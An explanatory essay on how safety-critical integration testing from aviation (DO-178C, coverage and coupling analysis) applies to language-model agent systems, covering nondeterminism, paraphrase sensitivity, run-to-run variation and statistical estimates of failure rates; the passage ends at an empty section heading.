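# Safety-critical integration testing and language-model agents: what transfers and what does not

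## What integration testing shows and what it assumes

Integration testing means running separately built parts together to find faults that appear only when the parts interact. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices rely on it because different teams and suppliers build their components, and a component can pass every test on its own but fail when connected to the others. For example, one unit might send airspeed in knots while another reads the figure as kilometres per hour. Where a failure can kill people, the manufacturer and regulator also use the test results as part of the evidence for deciding whether the whole product is acceptably safe.

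Developers now assemble software from language models in much the same way. A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. A developer can connect several of them to each other and to ordinary software, so that together they answer customers, change bookings or write code. Whether the combined system works safely is an integration problem, and aviation has decades of experience with such problems. How much of that experience applies to language models depends on what aviation's methods assume about the parts.

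### How engineers test aircraft software

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in December 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) describes its purpose as guiding the production of software that performs its intended function with enough confidence in safety to satisfy airworthiness rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts the standard as one way to show compliance, but not the only way. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow it in every applicable respect. The standard is still growing. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) lists a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, along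 with a new edition of the FAA's circular.

DO-178C describes objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows they have been met. The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm a failure could do. A separate safety process classifies the possible failures of each aircraft function and assigns the software a level. Of the four levels that carry test objectives, A is the strictest and D the lightest. Development then runs from the top down. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers break aircraft functions into systems, and systems into individual items of hardware and software. Testing goes in the opposite order, starting with small units of code, then software components running together, and then the software running on its target hardware.

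In requirements-based testing, engineers derive each test from a written requirement and record the link between the two. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure under DO-178B, the standard's previous edition. Engineers write tests for normal inputs and "robustness" tests for abnormal ones, then check that every requirement has both kinds. Passing every test supports the claim that the software does what its designers intended.

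It supports little beyond that, because the requirements may omit some of what the code does or describe it too coarsely. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer sets the "red" signal when the red lamp is lit, and another sets it when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. The two versions agree as long as exactly one lamp is lit. When all the lamps are dark, only the second version reports red, and a tester who works only from the requirement may not think to try that case.

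Requirements specify what a part must do, while an interface control document specifies what passes between two parts: the format, units, range, timing and meaning of each item. An engineer can use this document to identify the confusion over airspeed as a discrepancy, in a design review or on a test bench, without having to work out how the aircraft would have responded. Later analysis of how components affect one another also relies on designers having specified inputs, outputs and dependencies during design, as the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) notes.

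That study has two halves. Data coupling is the dependence of one component on data that it does not exclusively control. Control coupling is the influence of one component on what another executes; both definitions come from DO-178C, as *A Non-Intrusive Approach for Measuring Data and Control Coupling b/w Software Components* (2024) quotes them. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook*, written at Boeing for the FAA, treat coupling analysis as a measure of how completely the tests have exercised the integrated components. They look for four kinds of dependency:

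- sequencing, where one component must run before another
- timing, where a component or a chain of components must finish within a limit
- control flow, where a result in one component decides which branch another takes
- data flow, where one component sets a value that another uses.

DO-178B required engineers to confirm the couplings but didn't say how much confirmation was enough. Chilenski and Kurtz proposed that tests should exercise every dependency between components, and that someone must justify any dependency left untested. They expected this to need few new tests, since tests of realistic operation already exercise most dependencies and engineers only have to tag them. The analysis supports the safety claim with evidence that the intended interactions take place, and it helps to expose unintended ones.

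Structural coverage is the share of a program's structure that the tests have exercised. Engineers measure it after running the requirements-based tests, to find code that no requirement led anyone to test. Chilenski and Kurtz picture requirements and implementation as two overlapping areas. Checking the tests against the requirements will find a function that the programmers forgot to build, but will generally miss one that they added without being asked. Checking the tests against the code will find the added function, but will generally miss the forgotten one.

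Engineers also use coverage to decide when to stop testing. Hayhurst and colleagues call it an exit criterion and say the industry needs one because the statistical quality methods that work for physical devices do not work for software, and nobody can try every possible input. How strict the criterion is depends on the software level. At Level D, tests need to cover only the high-level requirements. Level C adds the detailed requirements, the couplings and every executable statement, and Level B adds every outcome of every decision. Level A adds MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. The weaker measures miss a good deal. In one of the tutorial's examples, a single test executes every statement of a short program and would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

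All this evidence applies to one version of the software. Configuration control records and freezes the exact version of every part, which links the evidence to the aircraft that flies. For software that mechanics can load in the field, the FAA expects a part number that someone can verify after loading, protection against corrupted or partial loads, and a mechanism that prevents accidental loading in flight. Before changing approved software, a developer must do a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and what needs verifying again. The FAA extends that analysis to tools, processors, configuration data, interfaces, and unedited components that the change might affect.

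Carmakers follow a comparable scheme under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Its levels run in the opposite order, with D the strictest. According to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools, an engineer sets the automotive level from the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. Much of the testing is similar. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC at level D, according to course slides from COINSE, a software-engineering research group.

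### From passed tests to a safety claim

Standards of this kind mostly specify the evidence that a developer must produce. SRI, a Californian research institute, contrasts them with assurance cases, documents that also set out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety. In DO-178C this argument is largely implicit, and Holloway has worked to make it explicit in several papers. Holloway (2012), in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, began by asking which assumptions the guidance relies on.

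For integration testing, the step from "these tests passed" to "the integrated system is acceptably safe" needs at least five premises.

1. **Repeatability.** A passed test will pass again. Given the same inputs and the same internal state, the software produces the same result, so one pass stands for every later run of that case.
2. **Specified interfaces.** A written specification fixes what may pass between the parts, and engineers or code can detect a violation.
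3. **A measure of test adequacy.** Engineers have some measure, such as coverage, that tells them when the tests suffice.
4. **A bounded task.** The requirements list what the system must do, and the conditions of use have stated limits.
5. **Fixed composition.** The system that engineers tested is the system in service, part for part and version for version.

Repeatability and fixed composition let engineers apply a result from the test bench to years of operation. A bounded task and a measure of adequacy let them extend it from the cases they tried to the far larger number they did not. Specified interfaces let them combine results about separate parts into a result about the whole. If one of these premises fails, the passed tests are still an accurate record of what happened, but they support a narrower conclusion.

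Even conventional systems meet the premises only approximately, and engineers work to keep them true. On repeatability, the FAA lists ordinary software features that can make execution unpredictable, such as dynamic memory allocation and contention for shared resources, and advises designers to identify a mitigation for each. The premise of a bounded task depends partly on judgement. Vidot and colleagues summarise the European certification rules as a demand that systems work safely "under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions", so someone must decide which conditions are foreseeable. Software that adapts its own behaviour strained the scheme before language models did. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* traced the difficulty of verifying such software to an assumption underlying requirements-based testing in both DO-178B and DO-178C, namely that the software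 does not adapt.

In all of these industries, the safety case has always included more than testing. Hazard analysis determines which failures matter and how strict the rest of the work must be. Reviews and analyses catch errors that no test would find, and process evidence such as plans, audits and problem reports shows that the team worked as it said it would. Developers who reuse older software must also examine its service history. At Levels A and B, the FAA recommends that they consider runtime protection mechanisms, since analysis beforehand may not be adequate. A safety claim can therefore still hold when a premise behind the tests is weak, but only if the other evidence is strong enough to make up for it.

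### What an agent system is

An agent system acts on someone's behalf using one or more language models, prompts, tools and orchestration code, which is ordinary code that routes work among the models. A prompt is the text a model receives, including standing instructions from the developer. A tool is a function that a model can request. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools into those that fetch data, those that take actions such as sending an email or updating a customer record, and those that call another agent. A model only produces text, so when it requests a tool, the orchestration code runs the tool and returns the result. This code also passes messages and enforces permissions.

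OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to divide work among agents. A manager agent can consult specialists and stay responsible for the reply, or control of the conversation can move to a specialist in a hand-off. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building such systems, presents a hand-off to the model as a tool with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the receiving agent gets the entire earlier conversation unless the developer adds a filter, whereas an aircraft interface might carry a few numbers with stated units and ranges.

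A small public example from that kit, an airline's customer-service desk, helps show how well the premises hold. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, extracted its layout directly from the source code in OpenAI's repository.

| Agent | Job | Tool it may call | Hands off to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Receives the customer and picks a specialist | None | Question-answering, seat-booking |
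| Question-answering | Answers common questions about flights | Question look-up | Triage |
| Seat-booking | Changes a passenger's seat | Seat update | Triage |

The two agents that do not own a tool may not use it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count 13 elements that a test suite could target: three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four hand-offs.

The prompts are short. In the copy of the code that AgentOps, a maker of monitoring software, published as *Airline Customer Service Agent*, the seat-booking agent has instructions to ask for the confirmation number, then the desired seat, and then call the update tool. The question-answering agent has instructions to use its look-up tool rather than its own knowledge. The agents share a record of the passenger name, confirmation number, seat number and flight number. The orchestration code sends each new customer message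 to whichever agent was last in control, so after a mistaken hand-off, the wrong agent keeps the conversation until it passes it back.

Some of this system is conventional software with conventional integration faults. The seat-update tool needs a flight number, which the orchestration code fills in when the triage agent hands over to the seat-booking agent. This is the kind of sequencing dependency Chilenski and Kurtz describe, and an ordinary test can exercise it. Such a test could also reveal that the tool writes the new seat into the shared record before checking that a flight number exists, so a call that fails the check has already changed the record.

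The language models weaken all five premises. On repeatability, the triage agent may hand a customer's message to the seat-booking agent in one run and reply to the identical message with a question in the next. On interfaces, the look-up tool accepts any sentence and searches it for fixed words. In AgentOps' copy, "Can I take luggage on the plane?" raises no error and returns the number of seats on the aircraft. On adequacy, tests can execute every line of the orchestration code without showing how much of the models' behaviour they have sampled, because that behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than branches a programmer wrote. On the bounded task, a customer can type anything, including requests for which nobody wrote a requirement, such as a plea to seat a nervous child beside a parent on a full flight. On composition, the airline may reach its model over the internet from a supplier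 who can alter it without any change to the airline's own code.

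## Repeatability: the same test with different results

When the airline's triage agent treats identical messages differently, engineers usually blame "nondeterminism", a word that covers three separate effects. Software may choose the model's next word partly at random. The server may do the same arithmetic in a different order, depending on how busy it is. And a model may respond differently to two differently worded requests that mean the same thing, even when every calculation is repeatable. Engineers who control the server can now remove the first two effects, but nobody has a comparable fix for the sensitivity to wording.

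### Random choice of tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The software converts the scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to e^(z/T). The lower the temperature, T, the more the probabilities are concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. Ordinary code called the decoder then draws a token with a pseudo-random number generator and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Because each token becomes part of the input to the next step, one different draw can change every probability that follows.

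Differences between runs may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent system the orchestration code converts the text into an action, so the action can change too. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that, for the same message, asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and recommends a human in a third.

Developers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Or they can keep the sampling and fix the seed, the number from which the generator starts, so that it makes the same draws each time. Not every supplier offers these controls. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature setting. A seed also controls only the draws, and Hydari and Iqbal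 point out that it cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing between runs.

### Arithmetic that depends on server load

At temperature zero the decoder makes no random choices, yet a commercial model can still return different text for identical prompts. Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits, so each addition may introduce a small error, and the total error depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

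Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable timing of a graphics processor's many cores is not the main reason the order varies, although many engineers had assumed it was. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a processor gave the same bits every time. A complete pass through a typical language model is also repeatable, as long as the server is handling exactly the same set of requests.

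That set is what changes. To use the hardware efficiently, a server groups requests from different users into a batch. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up each sum partly according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one long sum into pieces, compute them in parallel and add up the partial results. The same numbers are then added in a different order, so the total may differ slightly.

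*CoRun* (2026), a paper on deterministic serving, defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests there. Ordinary determinism is weaker, requiring only that identical batches give identical results. That is little use to an airline renting a model, because the airline can't reproduce the other customers' requests that shared the batch.

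Rounding differences are tiny, so under greedy decoding they matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unfinished recipe whose next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A shift of a thousandth reverses the order, and the rest of the text follows from the new word. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. In four models small enough to run on a single processor, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Longer answers probably differ between runs more often, since they contain more points where the chosen token can change.

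Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text of one model's solution on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For the other model, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points. A benchmark average can therefore stay nearly the same while individual answers change, which matters for safety tests because they usually concern individual cases.

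### Sensitivity to harmless rewording

Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. If a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the model receives different tokens and computes different scores, so it may choose a different action, even with greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server.

How often the same test gives different results depends on the model and the task. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether small models could handle minor jobs inside an agent system. The researchers kept the decoding the same and changed only the wording of the prompt, comparing the original with three neutral paraphrases. On some tasks the main score varied widely. This did not change their conclusion that the models were not good enough for those tasks, because they used the lower end of a confidence interval, which stayed below the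 pass mark for every phrasing.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no such swings. It tested models on questions about what to protect first, such as a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain. One model reworded the questions and two others checked the results, leaving 262 rewrites. The tested models answered each rewrite four times, and none of the eight comparisons showed a detectable change in how often they chose one kind of answer. The paper limits this finding to the kind of rewrite it used. The finding also concerns aggregate rates, which can hide changes in individual answers, as they did in the mathematics experiment.

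### How much agents vary from run to run

Agents act in a loop, so a small change in text can lead to a different tool call, a different result, and then a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three open models with two scaffolds (the code around the model) and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. For a given combination, the share of tasks solved varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

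Results still varied between runs at temperature zero. One combination at that setting solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. With another model, two runs typically diverged at the 56th token under greedy decoding, and at the 5th without it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent had to add a method to the web framework Django. The text was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. The experiment does not separate the effects of server arithmetic from those of the tools and test environment, so it cannot show how much of the remaining variation a batch-invariant server would remove.

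Averages also understate how unreliable a single pass is. One of the agents, running with ordinary sampling, solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ruled out variation from the environment by using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1.0. On a consistency scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. When tool sequences were more consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less consistent. Consistency in the arguments did not predict success, and Yagubyan concludes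 that variation in them is benign.

Differences in the arguments an agent passes to a tool may matter little when the argument is a search phrase or the format of a date, but a different dose of medicine is a different decision. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Two small open models each attempted 50 tasks five times at two temperatures. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these, some runs placed an order and others placed none. On 28, the runs differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured. On one task the agent recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77", as 118 and as 77. The smaller model was more consistent at the same temperature, with different orders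 on 10 of the 20 tasks where it placed an order in at least one run.

The benchmark's verdict missed much of this variation. On 22 of the 43 tasks, it reported the same failure on every run, although the agent's actions differed materially between runs. The models were weak, and no agent passed every run of a task while changing the substance of its order. The paper shows agents failing inconsistently, and it states that testing for inconsistent success would need stronger models.

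Their check on the server separates the causes better than any of the agent runs. They sent the same request 20 times in each of twelve greedy configurations. On a private server handling one request at a time, each configuration gave 20 identical answers. When other requests shared the server, four configurations each gave two or three different answers. Only the wording changed, and the three versions of one emergency recommendation named the same action. This is still a recognisable integration fault, because a developer who verifies repeatability on a private server and then deploys on a shared one has removed a condition the result depended on.

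Repeatability has improved less in newer models than their accuracy might suggest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research and file-handling tasks from one benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from another, after the researchers dropped those with known errors. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which do not let users set a temperature and so kept their default settings. The researchers also had a model write five paraphrases of each task.

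The researchers scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, four successes in five runs give 0.36, and an even split gives 0. All the models scored low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Models varied widely in how sensitive they were to paraphrased instructions, and the latest ones were modestly better. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, so a reworded instruction could disrupt an agent more than a technical fault.

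Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, rose only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible in the research tasks. Better models may still achieve repeatability, since an agent that succeeded almost every time would have to score close to 1 for consistency. But the average success rate can rise a lot before consistency gets that high, and the tasks that remain unpredictable may be the ones that matter for safety.

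### Whether deterministic serving solves the problem

If server load makes greedy decoding vary, engineers can fix the server. They have done so, and the resulting slowdown is shrinking rapidly. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (January 2026) described a case in which one request for deterministic output forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggested that such slowdowns might explain why people used deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

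By November, making results repeatable slowed responses much less. *BlockLock* (2026), which keeps the shape of the batch constant, added 5.4% to 6.9% to response time. Xin and colleagues report that Detent, which fixes the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two popular serving programs. Large developers also want repeatability. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), an engineer's account of the systems behind that Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels built for debugging and for consistency in later training.

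Repeatability no longer requires greedy decoding either. With fixed seeds and a temperature of 1, Detent reproduced all 512 test outputs bit for bit under different batches. This matters because greedy decoding can make an agent worse. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, a model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, though another model showed no real difference.

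So the objection is right about the arithmetic, and a team that runs its own model can have exact repeatability with a modest loss of speed. Detent guarantees matching outputs only within one deployment, one model and one configuration. When Xin and colleagues tuned the configuration for a different load, some of the text changed. A company that rents a model has to rely on its supplier for repeatability, and must still record what its own tools returned.

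Within those limits, determinism is very useful. If the airline's agent moves a passenger to the wrong seat, an engineer can replay the recorded messages and tool results, get the same output token for token, and then change one thing at a time to find the cause. When the team changes a prompt, it can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and know that any difference in the output comes from the change. An outside investigator with the same set-up can check that a logged answer came from the model.

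Determinism alone gives a tester no reason to expect the same result on a similar input. If an ordinary seat-booking program passes a test for row 14, the tester expects row 15 to work because the code handles both rows in the same way. That inference depends on the program's visible structure as well as its repeatability. A cryptographic hash function is perfectly repeatable, yet changing one letter of its input scrambles the whole output, so a result for one input is no guide to the results for similar inputs. Language models are far less sensitive to small changes in input, but people have to measure how sensitive they are on a given task, as the paraphrase experiments do.

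Nearly all the inputs an agent receives in service are also only similar to its test cases. It may never receive an exact copy of one, because the model's input includes the customer's own phrasing, the booking details and the conversation so far.

A repeatable test can even give false confidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe five runs of an agent with the same seed as "one draw repeated". Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference "kills" what matters about language models. They report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed on paraphrases, and that some dangerous outputs appeared only under repeated sampling. These are good reasons not to judge a model by one fixed output per prompt, but they don't rule out deterministic servers. A tester can run a thousand different seeds on such a server, see how the results vary, and then replay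 any failure exactly.

### Variation in conventional systems

Conventional systems also vary between runs because of the contention for shared resources that the FAA warns designers about. Two programs running on separate cores of one processor compete for memory, so each may take longer in one run than in the next. Concurrent programs can also interleave their steps in many orders. Joshi and colleagues borrow two terms from high-performance computing to distinguish what may vary from what may not. Internal determinism means that every step is the same in every run, while external determinism means that the final result is the same however the steps interleave.

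Engineers can often do without internal determinism, as long as the system's output is either the same every time or within a stated limit. A control program might take three milliseconds in one run and five in another. If the requirement allows ten, engineers can look for the worst case through analysis and testing under heavy load, then show that it is within the limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite an example from nuclear power, where the US regulator sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors. The same approach applies to the timing dependencies that aviation engineers examine in coupling analysis.

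Testers can set a limit on time because it is measured on a scale, but an agent's choices of action usually have no such scale. If an agent writes "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in another, testers can't measure how far the worst case lies beyond those two outputs. The two Django runs ended in opposite results after differing by a few words.

Developers can still limit what the agent does from outside the model. The airline's seat-booking agent has one tool and one permitted hand-off, so nothing it writes can make the orchestration code issue a refund. This resembles the conventional approach of letting the internals vary while restricting what reaches the outside world. The limit narrows the possible harm but does not make the agent repeatable, and the agent may still move the passenger to the wrong seat.

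Aviation testing assumes that the same test gives the same result, but agent systems in their usual form do not meet that assumption. An organisation that controls the model, the server and the records of tool results can make runs exactly repeatable. This slows the system by a few percent, which is worth accepting where an agent could injure someone, because the organisation can then replay an incident. Even with repeatable runs, a single pass is weaker evidence than in aviation, because it shows only that the agent can behave correctly on one wording of a request. To support a safety claim, testers have to estimate how often the agent fails across the range of possible wordings and random draws.

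## From pass or fail to failure rates

An estimate of an agent's failure rate needs a margin of error, and the team has to decide before testing what result it will accept. Suppose the airline decides its seat-booking agent may put a passenger in the wrong seat at most once in 1,000 requests. In aviation, a limit like this would follow from the hazard analysis. For agents, the project team usually sets it using its own judgement. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, and that teams set their own acceptable failure thresholds.

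### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's true failure rate. If the runs are independent of each other, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show that p is below 1 in 1,000, the tester chooses n so that an agent exactly at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 runs, all of which must succeed. If n runs all succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For twenty successful runs, that limit is about 15%. For a single pass, the exact formula gives a limit of 95%.

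The 95% means that the procedure has at most a one-in-twenty chance of accepting an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit. A plan that allows one failure gives the same assurance but needs about 4,740 runs. The team must choose its plan in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good raises the chance of accepting a bad agent. Repairing the agent after a failure creates a new version, so the count starts again.

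A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests is ten times better than the airline requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The runs can also be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a framework for testing agents statistically, puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 to $45,000. Short tasks are much cheaper, and those in the paper's experiments cost less than a cent each.

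### Test requests and real requests

The bound holds only if the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of single bookings and 5% of group bookings. If one test request in a hundred involves a group, the overall failure rate in testing will be about 0.15%. If groups make up a tenth of real requests, the rate in service will be about 0.6%, four times as high. Testers therefore have to sample requests in the proportions customers send them. Reliability engineers call this mix the operational profile, and it is hard to work out when an agent accepts any request. The bound does not cover a customer who deliberately searches for a request that breaks the agent, because that customer is not part of the usual mix.

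The runs must also be independent. Repeating one booking 3,000 times with different random seeds shows how often the agent fails on that booking, but little about any other. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to read the official hazard codes of nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. One model failed on 7 of its 87 valid runs, all on the same chemical. The researchers put its failure rate at 8% to 13% when they counted runs as independent, but at 12% to 42% when they counted chemicals instead.

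### Comparing two versions of an agent

More often, a developer wants to know whether a change has made the agent worse. If the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm and z₂ on the risk of missing a real difference. For a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Telling a 95% success rate from 90% then takes about 430 runs of each version. A tester who looks only for a decline needs about 340. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, and telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

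AgentAssay applies this kind of statistics automatically. It runs a test many times, computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares the interval with a threshold. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, if the threshold is 85% and an agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs, when the interval is about 79% to 96%, and still inconclusive after 100, when it is about 83% to 94%. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85%, so the verdict is "pass".

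AgentAssay reports a regression in a new version if the drop in pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. It passes the version if the difference is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect the minimum drop. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. These rules catch fewer regressions than Bhardwaj's calculation implies. If the true drop exactly equals the minimum, the observed drop will fall short of it about half the time, and AgentAssay will then not report a regression. A team that wants to catch drops of five percentage points should therefore set its minimum below five.

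To save runs, AgentAssay uses sequential testing, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester picks two hypotheses, for example that the agent passes 90% of the time or only 80%, and updates a score after every run. With these rates, a failure moves the score towards the worse hypothesis about six times as far as a pass moves it towards the better one. Testing stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a 90% agent and a 10% risk of accepting an 80% agent, the test ends after 20 runs if all of them pass. It takes about 54 runs on average, compared with roughly 100 for a test of fixed length.

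In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. But every run passed, and a sequential test accepts an agent soonest when there are no failures, so an agent that sometimes fails would need more runs to be accepted.

AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, covering features such as the tools the agent called, the number of steps and the length of the answer, and then tests whether two sets of fingerprints differ. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing. Pass-or-fail testing had nothing to detect, because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. The 86% measures sensitivity to changes in behaviour, which may be harmless. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from analysing recorded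 runs instead of making new ones. Recorded runs can serve as the baseline, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for regressions requires running that version.

### The limit for ultra-reliable software

A few thousand runs can support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. Aviation needs far stronger claims, because regulators want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

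Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot show this, even for deterministic software. Such software still fails at random times because its inputs arrive unpredictably. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

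Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rate of a real program as its developers removed one bug after another. By that curve, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the software and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. The tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to expect even odds that it will survive a billion more. Anyone who is confident after a shorter test must have got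 most of that confidence from something other than the test.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing drop to 1.3. Flight controls get ten or more inputs a second, so they cannot benefit, but some agents can. To show that an agent fails on fewer than one request in a million, testers need 3 million runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, 1,000 copies in parallel can finish in 50 hours.

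Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that once computing power allows very long simulated tests, the main doubt is whether the test set-up and the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, can be trusted. If the oracle never detects a certain kind of wrong booking, more runs will not reveal it.

The billion-hour limit is no reason to prefer conventional software to agents, because no test could demonstrate such a rate for the software in today's airliners either.

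### What engineers relied on instead

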